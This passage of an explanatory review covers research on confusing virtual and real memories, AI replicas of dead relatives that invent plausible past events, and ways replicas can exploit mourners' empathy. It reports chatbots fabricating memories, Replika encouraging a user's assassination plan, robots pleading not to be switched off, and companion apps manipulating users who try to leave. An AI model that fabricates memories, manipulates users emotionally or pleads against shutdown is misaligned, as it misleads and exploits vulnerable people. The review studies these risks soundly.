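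Participants also remembered physical toys as virtual, about as often as they made the opposite error. In the comparison with VR, they misremembered 15.8% of the physical toys as ones they had seen in the headset. *Remembering the physical as virtual*, an earlier experiment on augmented reality, is named after this kind of error. It could matter to users of replicas, because a man who has spent many evenings with a replica of his father might come to doubt that a conversation with his real father took place.

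Rubo and colleagues also found that, among the answers participants were most sure of, the error rate was highest for animals they had seen in VR. People who are sure of a memory have little reason to check it, so confident errors are the most likely to last.

It is hard to say whether people would do better or worse in everyday life. The same 30 toy animals came back in every round, so participants had to remember where they had seen each one in the current round, even if they had seen it elsewhere a few minutes earlier. That probably added errors. But participants were trying to remember the source, and had to do so for only a few minutes. Rubo and colleagues call for tests over longer periods.

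### Forgetting an object and misplacing it

Participants in this experiment had to choose between two sources and could not say they didn't know. Someone who had completely forgotten where they saw an animal would have had to guess, and would have been right half the time. The error rates therefore include wrong guesses as well as source confusion.

Researchers can separate the two by adding objects that participants have never seen and letting them answer "I didn't see it." The table below illustrates this with invented numbers.

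| Invented example | "I saw it in the room" | "I saw it in VR" | "I didn't see it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 objects in the real room | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 objects in VR | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| 100 objects that nobody showed | 5 | 3 | 92 |

Participants gave wrong answers about 40 of the 100 VR objects. They had forgotten 25 of these and remembered the other 15 as being in the real room. The rate of source confusion is therefore 15 of the 75 objects they remembered, or 20%. The true rate may be slightly lower, because participants also said they had seen five objects in the real room that they had never been shown (bottom row), so a few of the 15 may have been guesses.

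If these participants had been forced to choose between the room and VR, they would have guessed at the 25 forgotten objects and attributed 12 or 13 of them to the room. The error rate would have been about 27%, even though the participants would have been no more confused.

Forgetting can also hide a growing problem. If the researchers asked another group about the VR objects a year later, that group might attribute 15 to the room and 15 to VR, and have forgotten the other 70. The number wrongly placed in the room would still be 15, but that would now be half of the objects people remembered. For someone who has used a replica, the harm to their memory of the dead person would come from the few moments they still remember but no longer connect with a headset, not from the sessions they have forgotten.

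### What gives a virtual memory away

Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Real or Virtual?*, found that people still confuse VR with reality when they use current headsets. They also studied how their 29 participants told the two apart. Participants took poor rendering as a sign that a memory came from VR and relied on their assumptions about what VR can and cannot do.

In ordinary source monitoring, people use the details of a memory to judge where it came from. Someone who remembers a vase with jagged edges can conclude that it was virtual, but if they remember fine cracks in the glaze, they may conclude that it was real because they think no headset could show such detail.

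Better graphics would undermine both conclusions. Without jagged edges, some virtual objects would leave no sign that they were virtual. The assumption about the cracks would mislead people, since fine detail would no longer prove that an object was real. People who last tried VR years ago might be especially easy to fool because they would expect worse graphics. Bonnail and colleagues warn that increasing realism could leave users vulnerable to memory errors and manipulation.

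The evidence so far doesn't clearly support this prediction. According to Cheymol and Lopes, earlier studies suggest that neither the realism of a virtual scene nor the user's sense of being present in it affects how often people confuse virtual experiences with real ones. Rubo and colleagues let participants pick up and turn some of the animals, which should have made those memories richer, but it made no difference. The title of another study states its finding: *Viewing mock crimes in virtual reality increases presence without impacting memory*.

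One possible explanation is that the virtual scenes in these studies all looked obviously artificial. If so, moderate improvements in realism would not matter much, and confusion would rise only when the last visible flaws disappeared. This is a guess, but mixed reality headsets make it more relevant. In *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 26 people did realistic tasks in a mixed reality headset while virtual objects and overlays misled them about their surroundings. This changed the behavior of most participants, including many who had recognized that something was virtual.

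Wang and colleagues studied what people perceived and did, not what they remembered later. But a mistake in perception is harder to correct from memory. A person in Rubo and colleagues' experiment knew at the time that an animal was virtual and might later remember this. Someone who mistook a virtual cup for a real one never knew it was virtual, so they cannot recall that fact, however carefully they think about the memory.

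Designers could replace the lost clues, for example by giving virtual objects a colored outline. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) proposes a way to test whether visual cues reduce source confusion in augmented reality. A cue would work only if it became part of the memory. An outline around a virtual cup would not help a user who later remembered the cup but not the outline.

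Some clues that a memory came from virtual reality do not depend on the graphics. Users may remember putting on the headset, or reaching for something and feeling nothing. They can also consider whether the event was possible. An adult who remembers swimming with whales can ask when they were last near any, and someone who remembers their mother admiring a kitchen they bought after her death can tell that this did not really happen. This reasoning helps least when the virtual event could easily have happened, such as an ordinary afternoon in the old kitchen before she died.

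### Expecting the real room to match the virtual one

Slater had called for experiments on the ethics of VR and has since helped run one. In *Confusing virtual reality with reality* (Wiesing, Comadran and Slater, 2025), 49 people met a virtual experimenter in a virtual room. The experimenter invited them to sit on a chair, and 20% sat down without checking that a real chair was there. The experimenter also put a tablet in a drawer. A week later, in the real version of the room, 45% of participants expected to find a tablet in the same place.

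This is one of the few results from a delay of more than a few minutes, but it doesn't necessarily show a false memory. A participant could remember that the drawer was virtual and still think the researchers had probably copied its contents, since they had copied the rest of the room so carefully. Wiesing and colleagues similarly warn that people may inappropriately apply what they saw in VR to real-life problems, which makes them vulnerable to deception.

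Whether someone remembers an experience as virtual or real matters less if they are being deceived. Suppose a replica of a man's late father shows him a virtual study and tells him there is a will in the desk. The son may search the real desk, or accuse his sister of emptying it, even though he remembers that the replica told him about the will.

The virtual experimenter also influenced participants' implicit attitudes (associations people may not be aware of) through subtle differences in how it worded interview questions. This is not surprising, since human interviewers can do the same.

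Researchers who study eyewitnesses want to substitute virtual events for real ones because a staged crime is hard to repeat exactly. In *Virtual Reality Provides an Eyewitness Experience That Is Similar to Real*, Green (2025) had 141 people view an event live, on video or in VR. Such similarity is also a reason to expect people to confuse virtual events with real ones. But a person can remember a virtual robbery as well as a real one and still know it was virtual, so experiments on how well people remember an event can't measure how often they mistake its source.

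### Three points at which a headset could interfere

In the studies of toy animals and drawers, people misremembered or misapplied something from the virtual scene. A headset might also change how people remember events in their real lives. Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues explored this in 2023 through three online workshops with six extended reality researchers and six memory researchers. The participants invented scenarios in which extended reality manipulates someone's memory. Bonnail's team analyzed 48 of these, 22 of which the groups had discussed, and sorted them by when the technology interferes with memory.

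Augmented reality can alter a memory while it is being formed, a stage psychologists call encoding. In a scenario called "This You Should Remember", a woman named Louise wears augmented reality glasses that highlight whatever an AI system selects as worth remembering and blur the rest. People remember little of what they don't pay attention to, so the glasses would in effect determine what she remembers. In a hostile version, an attacker adds distractions to the view so that the wearer remembers less.

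Augmented reality can also affect a memory after the event but before the person recalls it. In "AR Eraser", Alex wants to get over a former partner and uses glasses to hide anything that might be a reminder. The glasses replace a photograph of the couple with another picture and hide the bench where the two first kissed. Memories that people rarely revisit tend to fade faster, so Alex might forget the relationship sooner. One expert objected that bad memories "also exist for a reason".

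Finally, it can happen during retrieval. In "Buy a Friend", Jenny shares a 3D recording of her party on a VR social network. Jim wasn't at the party, but he pays for a premium account and inserts a realistic copy of himself into the recording. When Jenny revisits the party in her headset, she sees Jim there and may later remember having a nice time with him. Of the 22 scenarios that the groups discussed, 14 took place during retrieval, six during encoding and two between those stages.

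These scenarios came from a brainstorming exercise, and Bonnail and colleagues did not build or test any of them. The experts based them on known features of memory, and 13 of the 22 were meant to do good, such as helping patients with trauma. Attention is known to affect memory, but that does not show how much a pair of glasses could change what Louise remembers about her day.

"Buy a Friend" is the scenario most relevant to digital replicas, because Jim puts a replica of himself into someone else's past. Bonnail and colleagues acknowledge that he could do the same with an edited photograph, but they think VR could have a stronger effect because it is richer and more realistic. Their reasoning is plausible, but doctored photographs and deepfakes had no such advantage over written accounts. Their evidence for VR comes partly from the children's experiment, in which VR produced more false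 memories than doing nothing, but not clearly more than imagination.

### Can a later session overwrite a real event?

Jim's plan would work only if a virtual version of a party can replace Jenny's memory of the real one. Slater and colleagues have proposed an experiment to test this, in which people would live through a real event, later experience an altered version of it in VR, and then try to remember the original.

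The closest experiment to this so far, by Cheymol and Lopes, had 24 participants and concerned a room, not an event. Participants first spent four minutes in a real meeting room, walking up to colored plastic balls as the experimenter named them. They then spent four minutes in a headset, where one group played a jigsaw puzzle game and the other looked for balls again in a virtual copy of the room. In the copy, the researchers had moved six objects, added six and changed the appearance or state of eight others. Participants left the room with the headset still on and then answered questions about the real room. They had not known that their memory would be tested.

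The altered copy seems to have affected people's memory of where two of the six moved objects were. Those who had seen the copy placed a fire extinguisher and a cup closer to their virtual positions than the puzzle group did. The other four objects showed no such shift, and the copy did not make people worse at remembering colors, shapes or whether a box was open. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often they remembered added objects as real. Five people who had seen the copy remembered a virtual backpack as real, compared with one in the puzzle group, but none of them remembered a virtual coat rack as real, compared with three in the puzzle group.

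Even the result for the two objects needs confirmation. Cheymol and Lopes base it on average distances and the number of people who marked a spot near each position, and report no significance test for it. They also give the same averages for the extinguisher and the cup (2.38 metres for one group and 2.9 for the other), which looks like a copying error.

Choosing the virtual position also doesn't prove that participants forgot the real one. They may have remembered both and picked the one they had seen more recently. Researchers could check by asking for a second guess. If people who first guessed the virtual position tended to choose the real one next, the original memory would still be there, and a reminder might bring it back.

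Bonnail and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a study that comes closer to a personal event. In it, Cuperus and colleagues found that manipulated VR replays could change how people remember a sports performance and how competent they feel. However, a memory of how well one played is partly opinion, which is probably easier to change than a memory of who was at a party.

VR does not seem to disturb earlier memories simply by coming after them. In *Effects of a Semantically Irrelevant Virtual Reality Experience on Memory and Emotion*, Son, Parker and Jamshidzadeh (2026) hoped it would, because they wanted a way to help firefighters and other emergency workers after traumatic events. They showed 107 people at a Texas university a three-minute film of a real house fire. The participants then spent three minutes sitting still, reading about the Red Sea, or watching a 360-degree film of it in a headset.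 The researchers chose the sea because it is in many ways the opposite of a fire.

Afterward, participants looked at 15 pairs of images, each with a real image from the film and an AI-generated fake, and picked the one they had seen. Guessing would have given a score of 50%. The group that sat still scored 71.4%, the readers 73.2% and the VR group 69.4%, and the differences were not significant. The VR film did increase positive feelings. Negative feelings fell in all three groups.

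This result does not rule out overwriting. Son and colleagues deliberately made the Red Sea film irrelevant to the fire, so it contained nothing that participants could confuse with what they had seen. A misleading film could have shown the same house but added a car in front. The study also tested memory immediately, and participants had only watched the fire on a television.

Nobody appears to have run the full experiment, in which people would see an altered VR version of a real event from their lives and take a memory test months later. To show that the headset matters, researchers would also need comparison groups that see the altered version on an ordinary screen or only hear about it. The experiment would be hard to justify ethically, because a successful result would mean that the researchers had damaged a participant's memory of their own life. They could reduce that risk by staging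 the original event themselves, such as a short tea with an actor, so that participants would lose little by misremembering it.

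## Can a replica of a dead person change how they are remembered?

The woman whose chatbot told her about the windy day and the scarf was 29 and had used it for six months. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026), the Fudan University study that first reported her case, calls her S17. She had chosen which of her grandmother's stories to give the chatbot and had used old recordings to recreate her grandmother's voice. When the chatbot mentioned the scarf, she seriously considered that she might have forgotten the day, rather than dismissing the story as a malfunction.

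No study appears to have documented a deadbot giving anyone a false memory of a dead person. S17's doubt is about the closest evidence there is. There are good reasons to expect deadbots to create false memories, mainly because of how language models produce text, but how often this happens and how much it changes what people remember are unknown.

### Where the scarf came from

Li and Lan do not describe the photograph or quote what S17 had told the chatbot, so readers cannot retrace exactly how this reply arose, but the general process is well understood.

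A language model writes a reply one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Its input is the conversation so far: the instruction to speak as the grandmother, S17's description of her, their earlier messages, and the photograph converted to numbers. From this the model calculates how probable each possible next piece is. The software picks one of the more probable pieces, with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

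Each choice affects the ones after it. Once the text mentions wind, a scarf becomes more likely. Once the grandmother has told the child to wear the scarf, the child must either obey or refuse, and stories about stubborn children are common. The model can thus produce a complete incident, with a tender ending, that nobody ever recorded.

| Part of the reply | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| A particular day outdoors | Supplied, in the photograph |
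| Strong wind | Inferred, if hair or clothes were blowing in the picture; otherwise invented |
| A grandmother who fusses about scarves | Supplied, if S17 had described her that way; otherwise inferred from how grandmothers usually talk |
| The child refusing and wrapping the scarf around her grandmother | Invented, unless S17 had once told the chatbot a similar story and forgotten doing so |

The model uses patterns from its training text to fill in whatever the user leaves out. MIT Media Lab's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal* describes a simulation of a man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. The simulation produced the phrase "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which sounds more like a newspaper than like him. A relative would probably notice that. A made-up detail about a grandmother's scarf is harder to notice because a grandmother worrying about the cold would suit almost any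 family.

All three kinds of detail sound alike because the model produces them the same way and in the same imitated voice. The model generates text that fits, whether or not it is true, so it might even have been very unlikely to produce the true story of that day, for example if S17's real grandmother had hated scarves.

A crude way to check a story is to show the chatbot the same photograph in a fresh conversation. If it now tells a story about rain and a lost umbrella instead of the scarf, at least one of the stories is probably invented. Getting the scarf story again would prove little, since it may just be the most probable one, or the chatbot may have saved it. *Conversational AI and the Temporal Ecology of Self-Reflection* describes how conversational systems carry summaries of earlier exchanges and biographical details into later ones. A saved scarf story could therefore reappear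 weeks later as an established fact about the grandmother.

Researchers can see more easily what a replica invents if they make one of themselves. In *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?*, Nieto McAvoy (2025) describes trying this with colleagues. A living person can tell that their replica has made up an outing, at least if it would have been memorable, but S17 would have needed her grandmother to make that check.

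### What 26 users described

Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China, aged 17 to 40, who had talked to a deadbot for at least a month. Twenty were women. Half had used a deadbot for more than six months, including two who had used one for two years. Half had recreated a grandparent and seven a parent. The other six had recreated a boyfriend, a brother, an uncle, a friend, a teacher and a celebrity. Twenty of the 26 used a general-purpose chatbot, most often ByteDance's Doubao, rather than a product made for mourners.

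The users were selective about what they put into the replicas. S17 included warm memories, her grandmother's illnesses and some regrets from her youth, but left out anything that might shame the family. Another woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. People make similar choices when they write a eulogy, but a eulogy lasts only minutes, whereas these choices shape the replica's behavior for as long as someone uses it.

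When a reply seemed wrong, users often tried to correct it. S8, a 40-year-old woman, told the replica of her father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." More commonly, users gently interrupted the conversation. Some made excuses for the chatbot. When a replica of one man's uncle kept forgetting things, the man attributed it to his uncle's old age.

Both habits could make later errors harder to notice. Correcting the father's manner makes the replica sound more like him, which also makes its false statements more believable. Excusing the uncle's lapses means treating a software fault as a sign of realism.

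Users can also correct only what they know to be wrong. One participant in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, a qualitative study of attitudes to griefbots, expected to find a replica "ridiculous" if it differed greatly from their memories. Someone like this would presumably reject a cheerful replica of a gloomy father, but might well accept its story of a fishing trip that never happened if he was gloomy in the story too.

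Obvious mistakes usefully remind people that they are talking to a replica. Li and Lan report that an illogical answer, or one that contradicted an established memory, could instantly break the user's immersion. As models improve, users will probably get fewer of these reminders, even if the models still invent plausible events.

Users imagined what the chatbot could not provide. One user's replica of her grandmother produced a message saying that it wanted to hug her and was sorry it could only do so "in emptiness". The user was so moved that she apologized in return. She had felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and the conversations made her feel forgiven. She told the researchers she knew it was not real, so this was not a false memory. Feeling forgiven may still affect how she thinks of her grandmother, who never had the chance to decide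 whether to forgive her.

### Stronger, kinder and less certain memories

Li and Lan report that some of the users' memories grew stronger. The chatbot kept returning to the stories users had given it, so users rehearsed them often. A 19-year-old woman said that many memories of her grandmother had felt vague when she tried to recall them alone, and that talking to the replica had deepened them.

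Rehearsal strengthens memories, so this is believable. But a memory can also become more vivid by picking up new details, and she had no way of telling which had happened. Rehearsing some memories can also make related ones harder to recall, which psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. If it occurs here, the stories users left out would fade faster than they otherwise would.

Users also idealized the dead. One user, S8, said she would gradually forget her father's stubbornness and sternness because "I don't want my father to become like that." She seems to have already wanted a gentler father, and with the replica she could talk to one.

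People also soften their memories of the dead without any software. In *'The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative'*, Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist behind the original shopping mall experiment, told Pillay that her grandfather had constantly yelled at his wife, but after he died he became "the most wonderful man in the world". Li and Lan had no comparison group of mourners without deadbots, so they cannot say whether S8 would have softened her memory of her father just as much on her own. A replica might add to the effect by acting out the gentler version every day, whereas Loftus's grandmother had only her own memory and a family that could remind her of the yelling.

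The last change Li and Lan describe is a blurring of old and new memories. In one of their two examples, a young man showed the replica of his grandfather recent photographs of his village and felt that their relationship was continuing. His new memories are of real conversations with a chatbot, and they are accurate as long as he remembers what he was talking to. Only the other example, from S17, concerns something that supposedly happened while the dead person was alive.

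### Why an interview would miss a complete false memory

The researchers learned of S17's case because she had doubts. If she had accepted the story, she might have told them fondly about a windy day with her grandmother, and they would have had no reason to question it. Interviews can find people who are unsure of a memory, but they will usually miss those who fully believe a false one. Li and Lan did not aim to measure accuracy, and they report no comparison of users' memories with relatives' accounts or chat records.

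The interview questions may also have led users to overstate the changes, much as leading questions shaped answers in eyewitness experiments. One question in the interview guide was whether the chatbot had "subtly influenced your actual memories", and another was whether users were creating new memories and stories with it.

The sample probably leans toward satisfied users. Li and Lan recruited on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, and the one-month minimum excluded anyone who quit sooner. They acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually open to new technology. They don't say how many of the 26 experienced blurring. They also don't report following anyone over time, so their sequence from reinforcement to blurring seems to rest on users' memories of their past states of mind.

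### Ward's argument

Helena Ward's "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* on November 3, 2026, gives reasons to think that many users could end up in S17's position. As SmarterArticles summarizes the paper, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People reconstruct their memories of the dead, and can absorb new information as they do so.
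2. A generative replica will produce some statements that misrepresent the dead person.
3. These statements reach the user through the same interface, in the same style and from the same apparent speaker as the accurate ones. Ward calls this "boundary conflation".
4. Users therefore find it hard to tell the two apart, and take some of the misrepresentations into their memory of the person.
5. Part of what shapes their idea of the person then comes from the replica. This is an epistemic harm, meaning that it damages what they know.

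Ward compares the user of a replica to someone reading a supposedly factual biography of a favorite author. Much of the book matches what the reader already knows, so the reader trusts the rest and forms a slightly different picture of the author. But some of the new passages are invented, and the reader can't tell which. In a replica of the user's mother, her familiar turns of phrase build trust in the same way as the familiar facts in the biography.

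Ward also names three things that make the fourth step more likely. People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are. They treat a source that responds to them as more capable than one that doesn't, which Ward calls a presence bias. And grief can impair thinking.

The second and third steps are hard to dispute for current language models. The fourth is a prediction about people, and nobody has tested it on the bereaved. In the nearest experiment, by Chan and colleagues, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot misremembered more of a robbery video. But they had seen the two-and-a-half-minute video only once, and it showed strangers, whereas a daughter may have known her father for 40 years.

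Her knowledge of him should protect her well against false claims about his character. It will help less with a claim about one afternoon in her childhood, and hardly at all with a claim about his life before she was born. The biography comparison fits this last case best, since most readers never met the author. If knowledge protects people this way, grandchildren are at greater risk than widows. Half of Li and Lan's participants had recreated a grandparent.

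The comparison also understates the problem. Thousands of people may read the same biography, and one of them may notice the invented chapter and complain, but often only one person reads a conversation with a replica. Li and Lan's participants valued the privacy of their deadbots because it spared them pressure from friends to move on, but that privacy also meant that nobody else was likely to notice an error.

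Ward does not think every replica will distort memory. SmarterArticles quotes the paper's abstract as calling the risk "contingent on design". Replicas that only play back recordings are the clearest example of a safer design. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* places HereAfter AI at this end of the range, along with StoryFile, for which people record video answers while alive. Such a system can still mislead if it picks an answer that doesn't fit the question. A woman who asks whether her mother was happy in her marriage might get an answer about her mother's career, although it would be in words her mother actually said.

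This offers little protection to people who make a deadbot out of Doubao or ChatGPT. They write the description themselves, and the company that built the chatbot may not know they are using it to imitate a dead person. Labeling invented statements would also be difficult, because the model keeps no record of which details it made up.

### Photographs, relatives and imagination

One objection is that people's memories of the dead were never reliable. Memory scientist Julia Shaw makes this point in Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, which does not mention replicas. Shaw doesn't trust her memories of her own life and sees no reason to trust her memories of a dead loved one, apart from desperately wanting to. Ward accepts that memories of someone can also shift when people picture how a dead mother would have reacted or listen to a brother's account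 of the past. But Ward claims that replicas pose a distinctive risk because users did not create the distortion themselves and cannot easily check it.

Photographs can create a misleading picture of a family. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes how Apple Photos assembles Christmases from different years into a video with sentimental music, which suggests that the family was always warm and harmonious. Quarrels may be missing because the algorithm left them out or because nobody photographed them. Such omissions resemble S17's decision to leave out family shame. Still, each unedited photograph shows something that happened and adds no new claims about the people in it.

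Animating a photograph adds movement, which the software has to make up. Pillay reports that in June 2025, Reddit's cofounder Alexis Ohanian used a tool from the company Midjourney to animate a picture of himself as a child in his late mother's arms. If people's movements are as individual as Madary and Metzinger think, the woman in the video has his mother's face but not her gestures. A child with no film of a parent would have little to compare such a video with, and might come to remember the parent moving that way. No experiment seems to have tested this, and in the study of AI-edited pictures of strangers, animation had no clear effect beyond that of the editing.

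Relatives also invent and embellish. A brother can insist for 30 years on a wrong version of a family holiday, but his account is still some evidence of what happened, because he was there or heard about it from someone who was. If he and his sister disagree, both have a reason to think again. The replica's account of the scarf is not evidence of this kind, because it either repeats what S17 supplied or is a guess.

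Ward's view is hardest to defend when replicas are compared with imagination. In the wedding experiment by Hyman and Pentland, guided imagery tripled the share of students who came to remember a false event, so people can deceive themselves without a replica. A replica might still be more convincing because it surprises people. A widow who imagines her husband's answer usually knows that she is making it up, and the answer tends to be one she expected. S17, by contrast, had never thought of the scarf. An unexpected detail feels as if it must have come from somebody else, and someone talking to a replica of their grandmother would naturally attribute it to her.

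The objection is right that a few false memories among replica users would be unremarkable. The important question is whether these users have more false memories than people who mourn with photographs and relatives, or ones that are harder to correct.

### Remembering with a partner who was not there

People often remember the dead together. Osler gives the example of a long-married couple talking about a past event. They add details, correct each other, and confirm that this is how things were. But if both have the same false memory, talking can make them more confident of it.

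Osler argues that chatbots can play both of these roles. They supply information, as a notebook does, and people also experience them as something like another person who can agree. To show how this could affect memory, Osler adapts a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In the original, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a New York museum in a notebook, which Clark and Chalmers regard as part of his memory. In Osler's version, Otto asks a chatbot for his favorite places in New York. The chatbot's list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist, and Otto goes looking for it. If the chatbot then generates a picture of Otto in the museum, he might come to remember a visit in some detail.

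In Osler's view, the false memory is spread across Otto and the chatbot, so he hallucinates "with" the AI. Philosophers disagree about whether a notebook or a chatbot can be part of someone's mind. The example works just as well if neither can, because Otto would still wander around Manhattan if the chatbot merely misinformed him.

Osler's second idea, that a chatbot may confirm and elaborate an error the user introduced, is more useful for understanding deadbots. Suppose a man wrongly remembers that his father came to his graduation, and mentions this when he sets up the replica. A month later, the replica generates a message congratulating him and describing how proud his father felt in the audience. The son now seems to have independent confirmation of his memory, but the replica has only added invented details to the mistake he supplied.

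This case is still hypothetical, like Otto's. Osler's main real example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. A companion chatbot on the app Replika had affirmed his belief that he was an assassin and encouraged his plan. Chail was suffering from psychosis and had formed the belief himself. His case is evidence that a chatbot can support a false belief, but it is little evidence that one can alter the memories of a mentally healthy mourner.

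The philosopher Pii Telakivi reached a similar view of chatbots in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology* in 2026. Telakivi argues that conversational AI needs its own category, separate from older memory aids such as diaries and from algorithms that personalize what people see. The proposed category, "quasi-social partners in a shared remembering process", already includes HereAfter AI and Replika.

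This describes the experience well, but it groups together two products that can contribute very different things. When HereAfter AI plays a dead man's story about his wedding, the memory comes from him. Replika can only repeat what its user has told it or generate something new. Since both may feel like partners in remembering, users of products like Replika have reason to be careful.

The company behind a chatbot can also change what the chatbot contributes. Osler imagines the company putting the record of Otto's past conversations behind a paywall. The chatbot would still answer his questions, but it would suggest generally popular places. If this happened to S17's chatbot, it could keep talking in a grandmother's voice with less information about S17's own grandmother, and more of what it said would be invented.

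### If users want closeness and not facts

Many people talk to a deadbot to feel near someone again, not to learn anything. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit may matter more than accuracy in making a replica feel real. On this view, objecting to a replica's factual errors misses the reason these people use it.

Ward replies that a generative replica produces new content regardless of what its user wants. A man who asks his simulated father about today's news will come away with a belief about what his father would have thought. Even if he only wants to feel close to his father, that closeness comes from conversation, which has to be about something.

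Ward is right that a replica can make new claims even when the user wants comfort, but people do not automatically believe everything they hear. Adults read novels about real kings without taking every scene as history, and a user who treats the replica as a kind of play may discount its statements in the same way. This skepticism could weaken with time. As with a virtual room or an edited picture, the son may forget that a chatbot produced the opinion about the election and remember it as his father's.

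Users who care mainly about emotional fit also have less reason to check facts, so an error that feels right is more likely to go uncorrected. Some of them may not mind. S17 took plenty of comfort from her replica, which she called a crutch that made her feel as if her grandmother were beside her, but she still wanted to know whether the day with the scarf had happened.

### How to measure the effect

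A good study would have to begin before anyone used a replica. Researchers could recruit bereaved people who were already planning to make one and ask each to record, say, 30 memories of the dead person and to rate traits such as patience and generosity. A relative could do the same separately. The researchers would store these records where participants could not see them.

Next, they would randomly assign participants to groups, much as Chan and colleagues did with their robbery video. One group would use a generative replica for several months, another would use a replica that only retrieved real messages and recordings, and a third would look through the same material without a chatbot. With participants' consent, the researchers would save every conversation and then identify statements about past events that appeared in none of the records. Some of these might be true by accident, so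 relatives would need to check them.

The memory test should measure more than how many invented stories people accept, because a plausible story can seem familiar even to someone who has never heard it. For comparison, researchers could have the same model generate similar stories for each participant and withhold them until the test. Participants would say whether they remembered each event, only believed it had happened, knew it from the replica or had never heard of it. In a hypothetical result, they might claim to remember 5 of 20 invented stories that came up in conversation and 2 of 20 that did not.

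25% − 10% = 15 percentage points

These 15 points would be the effect of hearing the stories from the replica. A second test a year later would show whether people had kept the stories but forgotten their source. Testing for idealization requires comparing groups instead. If everyone remembered their father as more patient after a year, but the change was much larger in the replica group, the replicas would probably have caused the difference.

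Such a study would have to be much larger than Li and Lan's. If 5% of people without a replica and 15% of those with one formed at least one false memory, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Such an experiment would raise fewer ethical problems than most experiments on false memory, because generative replicas make up stories by themselves and the researchers would not need to write any. At the end, participants could get their original records back, along with a list of what the replica had invented. But the researchers would have to decide in advance when to step in early, for example if a replica made up a story that the user's brother had stolen from their mother.

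## How can empathy for a replica be exploited?

A company can use a replica to take advantage of people without changing their memories. A man may know exactly which of his father's stories the software made up and still keep paying for it, tell it secrets, or put off cancelling because that would feel like abandoning his father. Each of these could benefit the company at his expense.

There is little direct evidence of companies exploiting people through replicas. Most of the relevant experiments used robots that pleaded not to be switched off or companion chatbots that tried to keep users from leaving. The best-documented case in which a replica may have swayed an important decision took place in an Arizona courtroom, where the replica moved the judge.

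### Why people feel for something artificial

People react to faces, voices and signs of distress before they consider the source. Knowing the source doesn't stop the reaction, which is why films make audiences cry. Very little can trigger it. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people.

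A replica also draws on the user's attachment to a particular person. If a stranger's synthetic voice says "I'm cold", the user may feel brief discomfort. She may react more strongly to the same words in her mother's voice, because she has spent a lifetime responding to them.

Users fill in much of what a replica lacks from memory. When a chatbot produces "I miss you", a widow can hear her husband's tone and picture his face, because the text includes no voice or image that could conflict with her memory. This may be why Manning and colleagues' participants found text replicas vivid when the model had only a brief description to work from. A replica that seems crude to an outsider could still move someone who knew the person well.

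The widow may be feeling love for her husband, which the replica brings out, or she may be worried about the replica itself, for example that it is lonely when she logs off. These feelings are easy to confuse. When one of Li and Lan's participants apologized to the chatbot that imitated her grandmother, she could have been comforting her grandmother or the chatbot. A rough test is to imagine the same software running under a stranger's name and face. If the participant would no longer care what happened to it, her concern was for her grandmother.

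An exploiter could use a person's concern for the software or their love for the person it imitates. "Please don't delete me" appeals to concern for the software, so it should be less effective on users who are sure that the software feels nothing. "Your mother would have wanted you to have this" appeals to love for the mother, which doesn't depend on any belief about software. A notice that the user is talking to a machine therefore addresses only appeals to concern for the software.

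### Robots that asked to stay on

In an early experiment, *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do* (Bartneck et al., 2007) measured how long people hesitated before switching off a robot. Participants hesitated three times as long when the robot had seemed intelligent and agreeable as when it had seemed neither.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2018), 85 participants each did tasks with a small humanoid robot called Nao, which acted like a human with some of them and like a machine with others. The researchers then let everyone choose whether to switch it off. With about half the participants, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark.

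People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected to being switched off. ZME Science reports that 14 of the 43 people who heard the plea left it on. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will.

Participants hesitated longest when a robot that had behaved like a machine suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. If so, some of the hesitation came from surprise rather than sympathy, so hesitation alone is a poor measure of empathy.

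Two thirds of the participants who heard the robot's plea still switched it off, and those who left it on gave up nothing. A replica that pleaded with its user to renew a subscription would be asking for more than the robot did, but in the voice of someone the user loved. The robot experiments cannot show which difference matters more, because all the participants had met the robot only minutes before.

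### A test for exploitation

Three questions help to decide whether a particular use of a replica exploits someone's empathy:

1. Whose interest does it serve?
2. Does the person know what is going on?
3. Would the person endorse it on reflection?

When a company and its customer both seem to gain, the judgment depends mostly on the third question. Profit doesn't settle the first, since a florist makes money from funerals while giving mourners the flowers they wanted. Knowledge doesn't settle the matter either, since people can recognize a sales trick and still fall for it.

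A person's opinion of a replica service is more informative before they sign up or after a week away from it. Someone in the middle of a conversation with their dead father may sincerely want it to go on all night, and after six months of such conversations they may have trouble judging the service. A company that wanted to respect that opinion could ask new customers how the replica should respond if they try to cancel, and presumably few would choose to have it beg.

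The Shandong family's deception fails the second question and perhaps the third, since the old woman might be furious to learn the truth. But it was not exploitation, because the family acted for her sake.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on software that pleads. The study tested companion apps, whose characters are friends, partners or fictional figures, but no replicas of users' loved ones.

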